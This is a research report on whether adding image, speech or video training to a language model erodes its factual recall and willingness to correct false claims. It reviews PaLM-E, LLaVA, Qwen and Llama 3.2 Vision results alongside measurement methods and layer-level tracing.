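# Does multimodal fine-tuning erode a language model's factual knowledge and skepticism?

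## How a text model is adapted to other inputs, and what can be lost

A multimodal language model accepts images, speech or other data as well as text. Developers usually build one by joining a finished text model to a network that processes images, then continuing to train the combination, according to Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) in *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*. In this report, the original text model is the backbone, the resulting model is the derived model, and the continued training is multimodal fine-tuning.

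A backbone has learned facts about the world, and its confidence matches its accuracy to some degree. It also tends to correct false claims and refuse dangerous requests. These abilities are all stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Training on pictures adjusts the same numbers for another purpose, so the earlier abilities may not survive.

### Encoder, connector and backbone

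A text model predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. It first replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers from a learned table. The later layers work on these vectors, but they can also process vectors from other sources. *PaLM-E* (Driess, Xia and colleagues, 2023) placed vectors computed from camera images or a robot's state among the word vectors, so that a prompt could ask what happened between two pictures. The language model processes both kinds of vector in the same way and outputs ordinary text.

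Two networks supply the extra vectors. An encoder, usually pretrained on images or recordings, turns a picture into a sequence of vectors, roughly one for each patch of the image. These vectors have the wrong length for the backbone, which also wasn't trained on vectors like them, so a connector maps them into the backbone's input space. The connector can be very small. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA, a vision assistant whose connector was a single matrix. Speech models use the same design with an audio encoder.

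### The two-stage LLaVA recipe

LLaVA's encoder came from CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, and its backbone was Vicuna, an open chat model. Training had two stages.

In stage one, Liu and colleagues trained only the connector and kept the weights of the encoder and backbone frozen, or unchanged. They prompted the model to briefly describe each of about 595,000 captioned images, and adjusted the connector's matrix until the backbone assigned high probability to the caption. A typed question without an image never passes through the connector, so after this stage the model answers it exactly as the original backbone did.

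Any damage to text behaviour starts in stage two, which trains the connector and the whole backbone together while the encoder stays frozen. The training set was 158,000 conversations, descriptions and reasoning exercises about images, which GPT-4 wrote from captions and object coordinates without access to the images. The loss covers only the assistant's side of each exchange, so training pulls the backbone towards both the style and the content of those answers.

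The successor, LLaVA-1.5, kept this order. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) gave the connector a second layer and added academic question sets, for 558,000 examples in stage one and 665,000 in stage two (*Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*). The larger version trained in about a day on eight processors. Because the recipe is public and takes little computing time, much of the research on what backbones lose concerns LLaVA-1.5 or close relatives. For instance, Srivastava, Harun and colleagues (2024) applied the recipe to nine backbones with 160 million to 7 billion parameters (*Improving Multimodal Large Language Models Using Continual Learning*).

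### Designs that spare the backbone, and designs without one

The obvious way to protect a backbone is to skip stage two. Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) did this in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, training only a 50-million-parameter connector for GLM-5.2, a text model with 743 billion parameters. On MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult multiple-choice questions about images, the system scored 56.8% with the images and 42.3% without them. *Omni-Embed-Mini* (2026) describes a search model, which turns inputs into vectors for retrieval, and keeps its original weights frozen. Text inputs are processed using only those weights, and separately trained versions have the same text scores to four decimal places.

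That guarantee covers only text prompts. When the prompt includes an image, a frozen backbone can behave quite differently, because the connector's vectors work much like instructions. Lee and colleagues discovered this by accident, in systems whose backbone weights stayed frozen throughout training. The first round of training used examples that left the reasoning section empty and went straight to the answer. Afterwards, even with reasoning mode on, a system with a 4-billion-parameter backbone wrote out reasoning for only 19% of MMMU-Pro questions, while one with a 14-billion-parameter backbone did so for 81%. A further round of reinforcement learning, on maths problems presented as images, restored the reasoning.

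Freezing the language model can also lower performance on image tasks. The frozen version of the smallest PaLM-E scored 70.3% on a standard test of questions about images, while the fully trained version scored 76.2%. Larger language models seem to help. Lee and colleagues kept the encoder and training recipe constant, and their MMMU-Pro scores rose from 31.9% at 4 billion parameters to 45.3% at 14 billion, but stopped rising at 32 billion.

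Another design leaves the prompt unchanged and adds new layers inside the backbone. These cross-attention layers update the text vectors with information from the image vectors. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025) contrasts Llama 3.2, which works this way, with LLaVA-OneVision and InternVL3, which insert images as additional tokens. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes placing a cross-attention layer after every fourth self-attention layer, which adds about 100 billion parameters to the 405-billion-parameter model. Because the new layers are separate from the old ones, a developer can train them without changing the original weights, but the architecture alone does not show whether a particular developer did so.

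Native multimodal models do not start from a finished text model. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) arranges designs on a scale from late fusion, where separate encoders feed a language model, through mid-fusion, where image features enter its intermediate layers, to early fusion, where one network handles every kind of input as tokens from the start. Wu and colleagues trained early-fusion models from scratch on up to 250 billion text tokens and 75 billion image-related tokens. On average across 16 text benchmarks, these models scored about as well as text-only models trained on the same amount of text. Such models cannot forget in the sense of declining from an earlier state. The nearest equivalent is the extra total computation needed to match a text-only model's predictions on text, which Wu and colleagues estimate at 4.7% to 16.9%, depending on the share of image data.

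### One question, three failures

Take an imagined case. A backbone, asked in text when the Eiffel Tower opened, correctly answers 1889. Its developer trains it further on images.

If the derived model now answers 1899 to the same typed question, that is an example of forgetting, which means the model has become worse at handling text.

Suppose instead that the model still answers 1889 to the typed question, but gives another year when the question is a recording, or a photograph of the tower with "When did this open?" underneath. The date is evidently still in the weights, but the model fails to retrieve it from the other input. This is called cross-modal misalignment. With the photograph, another possible explanation is that the model failed to recognise the tower.

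The remaining possibility is that the derived model has become more or less ready to answer or agree, while the stored facts may be intact. For example, it can give the date in either form, but when a user writes "It opened in 1899, didn't it?" it agrees, where the backbone would have corrected the user. Or a user asks when a café near the tower opened, and neither model has any information about the café. The backbone replies that it doesn't know, while the derived model gives a year.

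LLaVA's training data could plausibly cause such a shift. Liu and colleagues kept only questions with definite answers in the conversation examples, so those examples gave the model no practice in declining to answer. The original LLaVA also tended to answer "yes" to yes/no questions, which its developers attributed to a lack of such questions in the training data. On a test of false claims, a model with this habit would appear credulous even if it had lost no factual knowledge.

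When a model gives a wrong typed answer, it may have lost the fact or picked up a new habit of answering quickly and briefly. One wrong answer isn't enough to tell which. Asking again in another format helps, as does checking how much probability the model still gives to the correct answer.

### Measuring forgetting and misalignment

Cuervo, Seto and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Gap Between Text and Speech Understanding in LLMs*, give formulas for two of these failures. Both use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(A \,\|\, B)$, which is the average logarithm of the ratio of $A$'s probability for a token to $B$'s, taken over tokens drawn from distribution $A$. It is zero when the two distributions match and grows as $B$ gives less probability to tokens that are likely under $A$.

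Let $Q_\phi$ be the backbone, $P_\theta$ the derived model and $w$ a text drawn from natural language, $\mathcal{Q}$. Forgetting compares the two models' predictions for the next token after the same text:

$$F = \sum_{w \sim \mathcal{Q}} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(Q_\phi(w_{i+1} \mid w_{\le i}) \,\big\|\, P_\theta(w_{i+1} \mid w_{\le i})\big)$$

Misalignment involves the derived model alone. It compares the prediction after a text with the prediction after $c$, a version with the same content in which some or all of the words are speech:

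$$M = \sum_{(w,c) \sim \mathcal{Q}} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_\theta(w_{i+1} \mid w_{\le i}) \,\big\|\, P_\theta(w_{i+1} \mid c_{\le i})\big)$$

$F$ counts any departure from the backbone, including an improvement. Suppose the year is a single token, and the backbone gives 90% to 1889 and 10% to all other tokens combined. If the derived model gives 1889 only 60%, the divergence is about 0.23. If it gives 1889, the right answer, 99%, the divergence is still about 0.14. In Cuervo and colleagues' speech experiments, a higher $F$ did go with lower accuracy on text, so the measure is useful, but it needs to be read alongside an accuracy score. $M$ also misses some errors, because a model that gives the same wrong answer to text and to speech has no misalignment.

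Both quantities also depend on the text used to measure them. Cuervo and colleagues used web pages selected for educational value, where few sentences resemble a user insisting on a mistake. A derived model could therefore become much more agreeable with little change in $F$.

Srivastava and colleagues used a simpler measure, accuracy before multimodal training minus accuracy after it, so a positive number is a loss and a negative one a gain. They combined scores from several tests with a harmonic mean, which depends most on the lowest score, so good results on other tests cannot mask a collapse on one. Unlike $F$, this measure distinguishes losses from gains, but it only detects changes that make a right answer wrong or a wrong answer right.

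### Comparing a derived model with its backbone

Whatever the measure, the basic experiment is to give the backbone and the derived model the same text questions and compare their answers. Several things can make this comparison unreliable.

Prompt wording can distort a comparison of a model's factual knowledge before and after multimodal fine-tuning. For some of its training questions, LLaVA-1.5 used the instruction "Answer with the option's letter from the given choices directly." Many knowledge tests are multiple-choice, so a fine-tuned model may score higher because it has practiced answering with a letter. A test can also understate the fine-tuned model's knowledge if it presents the questions in a conversation format that suits only the original model.

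Developers also add text-only data to the training mix. LLaVA-1.5 included ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations, and *MM1* (2024) describes blending in a small amount of text-only data to improve how the model follows text instructions. If a model trained this way still does well on text tasks, its score is a fair description of the finished model but a poor estimate of how image training affects the underlying language model, because the added text may also have affected the score.

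The two models in a comparison can also differ in post-training, the later tuning that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. In *Unveiling Uncertainty*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024) compared several pairs of text-only and multimodal models on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Qwen-7B answered 42.4% of questions correctly, and Qwen-VL-Chat answered 50.0%. Qwen-VL-Chat had received chat tuning as well as vision, so the gain of nearly eight points cannot be attributed to vision alone. The pairs of Vicuna and LLaVA better isolate the effect of adding vision, because Vicuna was already a chat model.

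The most consequential mistake in measuring lost knowledge is to test the backbone on text and the derived model on images or recordings. Cuervo and colleagues deliberately define their "text–speech understanding gap" this way because it reflects what a user of a voice assistant would notice, but the resulting number mixes forgetting with misalignment. For the speech model Qwen2-Audio-7B, the gap averaged 17.8 points when measured this way and 2.2 points when both models received text, so the larger figure greatly overstates how much knowledge was lost.

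Comparing a multimodal model with its original text model also requires checking which text model it was built from. DiVA's developers reported freezing a Llama 3 backbone for this speech model. Cuervo and colleagues found that the released model appeared to be based on Llama 3.1 instead, and that its weights also differed from those of Llama 3.1.

### An early warning: PaLM-E

PaLM-E is no longer current, but many later papers start with it. Driess and colleagues at Google and TU Berlin built it in 2023 from PaLM backbones of three sizes, to control robots and answer questions about images. They then tested each backbone and the fully trained model derived from it on the same 21 text benchmarks, with one worked example in each prompt.

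| Backbone | Derived model | TriviaQA, backbone → derived (%) | Language generation, relative change | Language understanding, relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 8B | PaLM-E-12B | 48.5 → 10.1 | −87.3% | −15.0% |
| PaLM 62B | PaLM-E-84B | 72.7 → 31.8 | −61.6% | −4.3% |
| PaLM 540B | PaLM-E-562B | 81.4 → 74.6 | −3.8% | +0.4% |

The 87% is a relative fall, from an average of 32.4 points to 4.1. "Language generation" covered four tests. Three of them, including TriviaQA, ask for facts without supplying a text that contains them, so the result bears on factual recall more directly than the label suggests. But it does not show that the facts were lost from the weights. The fourth test, Lambada, asks for the last word of a passage and needs little stored knowledge, yet the smallest model's score on it fell from 57.8 to 1.4. Scores on mostly multiple-choice tests fell far less. A model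 that had largely lost its tendency to continue plain text would produce this pattern regardless of how much it still knew.

Such a loss is unsurprising given the training mix. Most of it was images with text, about 9% was robot data, and 0.5% was plain text from Wikipedia. The versions with a frozen backbone performed the same as the original PaLM models on these benchmarks.

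## Knowledge on text-only questions

Driess and colleagues trained PaLM-E on almost no plain text, so models built in other ways may not show the same losses. Later researchers also compared backbones with their multimodal versions on text-only questions and mostly found smaller losses. Models with up to 7 billion parameters, trained with the LLaVA recipe, did worse than their backbones on some tests and better on others. The larger models that Alibaba's Qwen team released in 2025 and 2026 score close to their text counterparts on broad exams. Few of these tests isolate factual recall, so it is less clear how many facts the models lost.

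### Nine backbones and one recipe

Srivastava and colleagues chose their nine backbones to compare models of different sizes, and models with and without instruction tuning, which is extra training on requests and good responses. Six came from Pythia, a family of open models in many sizes. The others were Phi-2, Llama 2 and Vicuna 1.5, which is Llama 2 after instruction tuning.

Srivastava and colleagues tested each model on five text benchmarks before and after the LLaVA-1.5 training. They classify Lambada, which tests predicting the last word of a passage, as generation and the other four as understanding. ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge contain school science questions, while Winogrande and WSC test whether a model can identify which person or thing an ambiguous word refers to. The harmonic mean of all five accuracies fell for five models and rose for four. The results are clearer when the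 two groups of tests are separated. In the table, a negative number is a gain.

| Backbone | Parameters | Loss in understanding (points) | Loss in generation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 160 million | 0.94 | 12.01 |
| Pythia | 410 million | −1.19 | 8.62 |
| Pythia | 1 billion | −1.63 | 4.95 |
| Pythia | 1.4 billion | 0.55 | 8.07 |
| Pythia, instruction-tuned | 1.4 billion | −1.20 | −1.01 |
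| Pythia | 2.8 billion | 1.74 | 9.18 |
| Phi-2 | 3 billion | 2.60 | 4.39 |
| Vicuna 1.5 | 7 billion | −0.98 | 2.04 |
| Llama 2 | 7 billion | −2.15 | −0.43 |

On average the models lost 5.3 points in generation and none in understanding. Srivastava and colleagues suggest that visual questions teach common sense and world knowledge, which help on the understanding tests. That is possible, but the gains are small, and some come from small tests. Llama 2 improved most on WSC, by about seven points, which is about 20 more correct answers on a set of 273 questions.

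The generation column uses only Lambada, so its losses, like PaLM-E's, may reflect a weaker tendency to continue plain text rather than lost knowledge.

Model size had a less regular effect than in PaLM-E. The smallest Pythia lost the most in generation, but the 2.8-billion-parameter model lost nearly twice as much as the 1-billion-parameter one. The two 7-billion-parameter models lost little, but they also differ from Pythia in their original training data, so size may not be the reason.

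The evidence that instruction tuning protects against forgetting is weaker than Srivastava and colleagues suggest. The Pythia pair fits their conclusion that instruction-tuned backbones forget little or nothing. Over all five tests, the untuned model lost 2.2 points and the tuned one gained 1.2. But in the other pair, the untuned Llama 2 gained 1.8 points and the tuned Vicuna only 0.4. Even in the Pythia pair, the tuned model had much less to lose, since it scored 33.8% on Lambada before any visual training, while the untuned model scored 49.0% before and 40.9% afterwards. Instruction tuning may already have caused the loss that visual training would otherwise have caused.

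Srivastava and colleagues test factual recall only in an appendix, where they gave the smallest Pythia model questions from TriviaQA and WebQuestions to answer from memory. After training with the standard recipe, the model lost between 40% and 64% of its original score across these two sets and Lambada. These losses are relative, and the model knew few facts to begin with, so they are weak evidence about models that people actually use.

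### What the remedies achieved

Srivastava and colleagues also tried to prevent the losses with methods from continual learning, the study of how to train a network on new tasks without making it worse at old ones. One method, LoRA, freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to them. Another, soft targets, trains the model to give the correct next token a probability slightly below the usual 100%, in this case 99%, and splits the remaining 1% equally among all other tokens in the vocabulary. This reduces the pressure on the model to rule out alternatives completely. A third, mSGM, combines the two.

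The 160-million-parameter Pythia started with a combined text score of 32.6. It lost 7.8 points under the standard recipe, 2.8 with soft targets, 2.7 with mSGM and 1.7 with LoRA. Srivastava and colleagues say soft targets caused the least forgetting, but their results show a smaller loss with LoRA. The stronger argument for soft targets is that they doubled the combined score on image questions, from 5.3 to 10.6, whereas LoRA cut it to 2.4. With the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia, soft targets beat the standard recipe by 8 points in generation and 2 in understanding, with almost the same accuracy on images.

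LoRA's result also depended heavily on its settings. Two other configurations lost 9.3 and 11.6 points, more than the standard recipe did. Freezing the original weights evidently doesn't always prevent such losses, because a learned correction can change the model's behaviour as much as changing those weights can.

In a second experiment, Srivastava and colleagues split LLaVA's training data into four batches and trained the 410-million-parameter Pythia on them in sequence. This let them test rehearsal, which mixes 1% of each earlier batch into the current one. Rehearsal alone hardly changed the final loss, which was 7.7 points with or without it. Combining it with mSGM reduced the loss to 2.8 points, while soft targets, which had done best in the first experiment, raised it to 10.9. The rehearsed examples came only from LLaVA's data, so the experiment did not test replaying the backbone's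 original training text.

The losses at each stage of training are more informative than the final figures. Under the standard recipe, the model had lost 12.2 points after training on general visual questions, but its total loss had shrunk to 5.0 after the next batch, on reading text in images. It is hard to see how questions about book covers and captions for photographs could have retaught the model what it had regained. More likely, part of the ability was still in the weights, and the general visual questions, many of which call for an answer of a word or two, had temporarily changed how the model responded.

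### Mathematics, common sense and time

Ratzlaff, Luo and colleagues (2025) found in *Training-Free Mitigation of Language Reasoning Degradation After Multimodal Instruction Tuning* that similar training can affect two backbones of the same size very differently. They compared LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-1.6, both built on Vicuna, with a version of LLaVA-1.6 built on Mistral, another open model with 7 billion parameters. To exclude vision, they extracted the language weights from each derived model and tested them exactly as they did its backbone.

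The Mistral version scored below its backbone on seven of eight tests, including the broad exam MMLU, while the two Vicuna versions matched or beat their backbone on most tests. The Vicuna versions performed similarly even though LLaVA-1.6 had a revised training set, so Ratzlaff and colleagues conclude that the backbone matters more than the visual training data. They also suggest that stronger backbones lose more, since Mistral started out as the better model. This is a guess, because they compared only two backbones, which differ in many other ways. Llama 2 outscored every Pythia model in the earlier study, yet it improved after multimodal fine-tuning.

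In all three derived models, accuracy fell on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and rose on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test about everyday situations. The fall on GSM8K may reflect a weaker ability to write long solutions rather than a loss of mathematical ability. GSM8K was the only test on which the models saw worked examples and wrote out their reasoning, and LLaVA's training includes many questions with very short answers.

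To explain the gain, Ratzlaff and colleagues examined 60 CommonsenseQA questions that a derived model got right and its backbone got wrong. They judged that a picture could convey the relevant knowledge for 60% of them. One such question asked where cars usually travel very fast. They did not sort the questions that both models got right or that only the backbone got right, so 60% might be typical of the whole test, which is largely about familiar objects and places. The gain could also come from practice with multiple-choice questions, since LLaVA-1.5's training data contains about 66,000 of them.

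More recent models show a similar weakness in reasoning about time. In *Lost in Adaptation*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the language parts of three models that accept video: LongVA-7B, InternVL3-8B and Qwen3-VL-4B. Without any video, each answered nearly 10,000 questions from the TempReason test, some about what happened at a given time and others about how two events relate in time. Each adapted model scored lower than the text model Fu and colleagues paired it with. InternVL3 scored 13.2% on relations between events, compared with 16.4% for its text model, and Qwen3-VL-4B scored 17.2% overall, compared with 18.2%.

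These are drops of one to three points from scores that were already low. The instructions also required a short answer without explanation, which makes such problems harder to solve. More importantly, every prompt supplied the facts needed for the answer, so a model could fail this test without having lost any knowledge. Fu and colleagues recovered some or all of the loss by blending the text model's attention weights back into the model derived from it.

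### Recent Qwen models and their text counterparts

Three reports from the Qwen team allow a comparison at much larger scale, because each lists text-only scores next to those of a related model. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (Bai, Cai and colleagues, 2025) describes models for text, images and video. The *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025) covers a model that also accepts sound and can speak, and the *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) describes its successor.

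Each cell in the table below gives the related model's score first and the multimodal model's second, in percent. All the models are versions that answer without a long reasoning phase. MMLU-Redux is a corrected version of MMLU, and MMLU-Pro is a harder one. SuperGPQA and GPQA contain graduate-level questions, AIME-25 is a mathematics competition, and IFEval tests whether a response follows explicit instructions, such as those about length.

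| Multimodal model | Related model | MMLU-Redux | MMLU-Pro | SuperGPQA | GPQA | AIME-25 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | Qwen3-4B-2507 | 84.2 / 81.5 | 69.6 / 67.1 | 42.8 / 40.3 | 62.0 / 55.9 | 47.4 / 46.6 | 83.4 / 82.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | Qwen3-30B-2507 | 89.3 / 88.4 | 78.4 / 77.8 | 53.4 / 53.1 | 70.4 / 70.4 | 61.3 / 69.3 | 84.7 / 85.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | Qwen3-235B-2507 | 93.1 / 92.2 | 83.0 / 81.8 | 62.6 / 60.4 | 77.5 / 74.3 | 70.3 / 74.7 | 88.7 / 87.8 |
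| Qwen3-Omni-30B | Qwen3-30B-2507 | 89.3 / 86.6 | – | – | 70.4 / 69.6 | 61.3 / 65.0 | 84.7 / 81.0 |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | Qwen3.5-Plus | 94.3 / 94.2 | 86.8 / 85.9 | 67.4 / 66.4 | 85.9 / 83.9 | – | 89.7 / 89.7 |

The multimodal models almost always score lower on the four exams, but usually by less than three points. The 4-billion-parameter model has the largest gaps, as expected if small models lose more, but the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL stays closer to its counterpart than the 235-billion-parameter one does. Competition mathematics scores rise in three of the four available comparisons, whereas Ratzlaff and colleagues saw GSM8K scores fall.

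The developers describe these results a little generously. The largest Qwen3-VL trails the text model in the table on 12 of the 17 tests listed, although Bai and colleagues say it surpasses its text-only counterpart on most language benchmarks. The version that reasons at length before answering trails on 19 of 22. Most of these gaps are small. The *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* calls its model's text ability "on par" with the text-only version, which is reasonable for most tests. One exception is ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, where the model scores 76.0% and the text-only version scores 90.0%.

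### Why near-equal scores are hard to interpret

The result depends heavily on which text model the developers choose for comparison. Bai and colleagues compared Qwen3-VL-30B with two versions of the same text model. On MMLU-Pro, Qwen3-VL-30B scored 77.8%, almost nine points above the original version (69.1%) and slightly below a later one, labelled 2507 (78.4%). The 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL has only an older text model for comparison. On the mathematics benchmark AIME-25, Qwen3-VL scored 66.2% and the older model scored 20.2%. Better post-training is a much more likely explanation for that 46-point gain than training on images.

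None of the text models in the table is clearly the starting point for the multimodal training. Bai and colleagues say that they built Qwen3-VL on Qwen3 backbones, but the 2507 models are finished assistants with their own post-training. They may share a base with the multimodal models rather than be the models those were trained from, in which case a gap could come from changes to either model. The Qwen3.5-Omni comparison is further from ideal because its developers call Qwen3.5-Plus a text-only counterpart but also report its scores on images. The comparison therefore measures the effect of adding audio to a model that could already process images.

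Unlike PaLM-E, these multimodal models were also trained on a great deal of new text. In the main training stage, text made up about 0.57 trillion of roughly 2 trillion tokens for Qwen3-Omni and 0.92 trillion of about 4 trillion for Qwen3.5-Omni. Bai and colleagues do not give a share for Qwen3-VL, but they included text in every stage that changed the backbone's weights and raised its proportion in the second of those stages.

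Post-training added more text-only data. A third of the 1.2 million examples in Qwen3-VL's supervised tuning were text only. Its developers then used text alone for distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a stronger teacher. In one phase of its own distillation, Qwen3-Omni-30B learned to match the token probabilities of Qwen3-32B or Qwen3-235B. If image and audio training had erased some facts, distillation from a larger model in the same family could have restored them.

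The scores do show that developers can add vision and hearing at this scale without a large decline on text exams. Isolating the effect of the images and sound requires comparing models trained on the same text with and without the other data. The *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* compares three such 30-billion-parameter base models, which have had no post-training. One was trained on text alone, one also on images, and one on all the kinds of data. The report found no decline in language ability. This is better evidence than the table above, because neither extra text nor post-training could have made up for a loss.

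### Few of the tests isolate facts

A test measures factual recall most directly when the answer doesn't appear in the prompt, even as one of several options. TriviaQA and WebQuestions work this way when the model has no documents to consult. So does SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions with one correct answer each.

Most of the evidence comes from tests that do not isolate factual recall. MMLU and its successors require knowledge, but they list the possible answers, so a model can recognise a fact it could not have produced, or eliminate the wrong options by reasoning. GPQA also requires difficult scientific reasoning. GSM8K and AIME-25 require hardly any facts outside mathematics, Winogrande and WSC rely on everyday common sense, and IFEval tests instruction following.

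For large recent models, the evidence on stored facts comes almost entirely from multiple-choice exams. Ratzlaff and colleagues used no closed-book questions, and the text comparisons in the three Qwen reports include neither SimpleQA nor TriviaQA. Driess and colleagues did test PaLM-E and its backbones on closed-book questions, and Srivastava and colleagues did the same for one very small Pythia model.

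Such exams could miss a loss of knowledge. They mostly cover established subject matter, which appears many times in a model's original training data. Fine-tuning may more easily erase a fact that appeared only a few times, such as the birthplace of a minor politician, and an exam would rarely test for it.

Closed-book tests can underestimate what a model knows. A model that has become more willing to say "I don't know" will score lower even if its knowledge hasn't changed, and strict grading can reject a correct answer because of its wording. A convincing study would give the backbone and the derived model the same questions about common and rare facts, phrase each question in several ways, and count refusals separately from wrong answers.

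## Recalling facts about what an image shows

To answer a factual question about a photograph, a model has to recognise the subject and then recall a fact about it. Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *Too Late to Recall*, call this the two-hop problem. They argue that many derived models recognise the subject too late in their computation to make full use of the facts stored in the backbone.

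"Too late" refers to the order of the layers. To produce a token, a language model passes its vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention moves information between token positions, and a small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms the vector at each position separately. Earlier research on text models attributed much of factual recall to the MLPs in the early layers. When a prompt contains the words "Perito Moreno Glacier", these MLPs add associated facts, such as the country, to the vectors at those words' positions. Later layers carry "Argentina" to the end of the prompt, where the answer begins.

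A photograph of the glacier does not contain those words. If the network identifies the glacier only in its middle layers, the earlier MLPs that would have supplied "Argentina" have already run, and the computation does not return to them.

### Names against pictures

Venhoff and colleagues took images from a collection based on Wikipedia and had GPT-4.1 write 15,000 questions about the images' subjects without naming them. They asked each derived model to identify the subject and discarded the question if the model failed. If it succeeded, it answered the question from the image, while its backbone answered the same question with the subject's correct name given in text. Both had to reply in one to five words. The researchers tested each of 14 model pairs until it had answered 1,000 valid questions.

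The table shows the percentage of correct answers for 12 of the pairs. The last two columns come from a second run, in which the models wrote a few sentences of reasoning before answering.

| Derived model | Text model | Name | Image | Name, with reasoning | Image, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-MORE-8B | Llama 3.1 8B | 41 | 23 | 46 | 28 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Llama 2 7B | 30 | 19 | 35 | 18 |
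| LLaVA-1.5-13B | Llama 2 13B | 44 | 28 | 45 | 37 |
| Pixtral-12B | Mistral NeMo | 41 | 36 | 45 | 48 |
| Pixtral-Large-124B | Mistral Large 2 | 68 | 56 | 72 | 71 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | 30 | 28 | 35 | 43 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Qwen2.5-72B | 49 | 53 | 52 | 56 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | Llama 3.1 8B | 36 | 31 | 42 | 40 |
| Gemma 3 12B | same model | 40 | 40 | 41 | 46 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | same model | 66 | 63 | 70 | 70 |
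| Llama 4 Maverick | same model | 75 | 71 | 79 | 77 |
| GPT-4o | same model | 77 | 73 | 79 | 79 |

Without reasoning, 11 of the 14 models scored lower from images. The LLaVA models, which had relatively little multimodal training, lost the most. Pixtral-Large fell by 12 points despite its size. Qwen2.5-VL-72B gained four points, and both Gemma 3 models scored the same either way. Venhoff and colleagues suggest that Qwen2.5-VL did well because its multimodal training covered more than 4 trillion tokens.

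### Access or forgetting?

Like the text–speech gap, this comparison does not separate forgetting from poor access. Separating them requires also testing the derived model with the name given in text. Each native model answered in both conditions, so any gap between its results reflects access alone.

In *Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models*, Cohen, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) compared how well several vision-language models built from language models answer questions about a subject when given its name and when given its picture. They collected images of celebrities, landmarks, paintings and logos, and tested each model only on images whose subjects it could identify. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 45.3% of questions correctly from names and 27.6% from pictures. The gap was 12.1 percentage points for LLaVA-1.6-34B and 4.3 for Qwen2-VL.

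Changing only the form of the question lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's score by almost 18 points, more than the 11-point gap that Venhoff and colleagues found between this model and a text model. The two figures come from different questions, so one can't be subtracted from the other, but poor access to stored facts could plausibly explain the whole 11-point gap. One type of error also suggests poor access. When asked to name a celebrity's spouse or parent, models often gave the celebrity's own name, as though they had completed only the recognition step.

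The model pairings add some uncertainty. Venhoff and colleagues compared LLaVA-1.5 with the chat version of Llama 2, but LLaVA-1.5's backbone was Vicuna. The rows also use different questions, because each derived model recognised different subjects, which is presumably why Llama 3.1 8B scores 41% in one row and 36% in another.

Some of the gaps are also too small to interpret. If two models have true accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$, and each answers $n$ independent questions, the standard error of the difference is

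$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with scores of 30% and 28% on 1,000 questions, this gives

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.30 \times 0.70 + 0.28 \times 0.72}{1000}} \approx 0.020$$

The 95% margin is 1.96 times as large, or about 4 points, so a 2-point drop could easily be chance. So could Gemini's 3-point drop and Qwen2.5-VL-72B's 4-point gain. The 4-point drops of GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick are borderline.

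The formula somewhat overstates the margin of error here, because both models in a pair answered the same questions. If exactly one of the two was right on 10% of the questions, the margin for Qwen2.5-VL-7B would be about 2 points, and at 20% it would be 2.8. Rounding the scores to whole percentages adds up to one more point of uncertainty. The large losses of the LLaVA models and Pixtral-Large exceed the uncertainty under any of these assumptions, but the count of 11 declines out of 14 is uncertain.

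### Llama 3.2 Vision and its unchanged weights

Llama 3.2 Vision scored 31% when shown images, five points below Llama 3.1 when given names. The gap is slightly larger than the margin of about 4 points, yet forgetting may be impossible here. According to Meta's release announcement, *Llama 3.2* (2024), Meta trained the image encoder and the new cross-attention layers but "intentionally did not update the language-model parameters", so that developers could substitute the model for Llama 3.1 without any change in text abilities.

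*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes Meta's earlier vision experiments in more detail. The developers froze the text weights while training on about 6 billion image-text pairs. Before fine-tuning on conversations, they replaced these weights with those of the instruction-tuned text model and kept those frozen too. They then applied preference training, which uses comparisons between better and worse answers, to the vision components.

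If the released model followed the same procedure throughout, it should answer typed questions just as Llama 3.1 does, and its drop on images would come from failing to retrieve facts it still stores. In its announcement, Meta says it followed this procedure during adapter training but doesn't say whether it did so in the later rounds of tuning. Comparing the released weights with those of Llama 3.1 would show whether it did.

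### Tracing recall through the layers

Venhoff and colleagues next looked for the parts of each network that contribute to recall. They studied three LLaVA models with large losses, along with Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which had little or no loss. Their first method, attribution patching, used 100 correctly answered questions per model and had four steps:

1. Run the model normally and record the output of every attention and MLP part.
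2. Add random noise to the vectors for the subject's name, or for the image, and run the model again.
3. Measure how far the prediction has moved, using the KL divergence $L$ between the normal and noisy predictions.
4. Estimate how much of that movement each part accounts for.

The estimate for part $\ell$ at token $t$ is

$$a_\ell(t) = \left|\sum_d \frac{\partial L}{\partial H^{\text{noisy}}_\ell(t,d)}\left(H^{\text{normal}}_\ell(t,d) - H^{\text{noisy}}_\ell(t,d)\right)\right|$$

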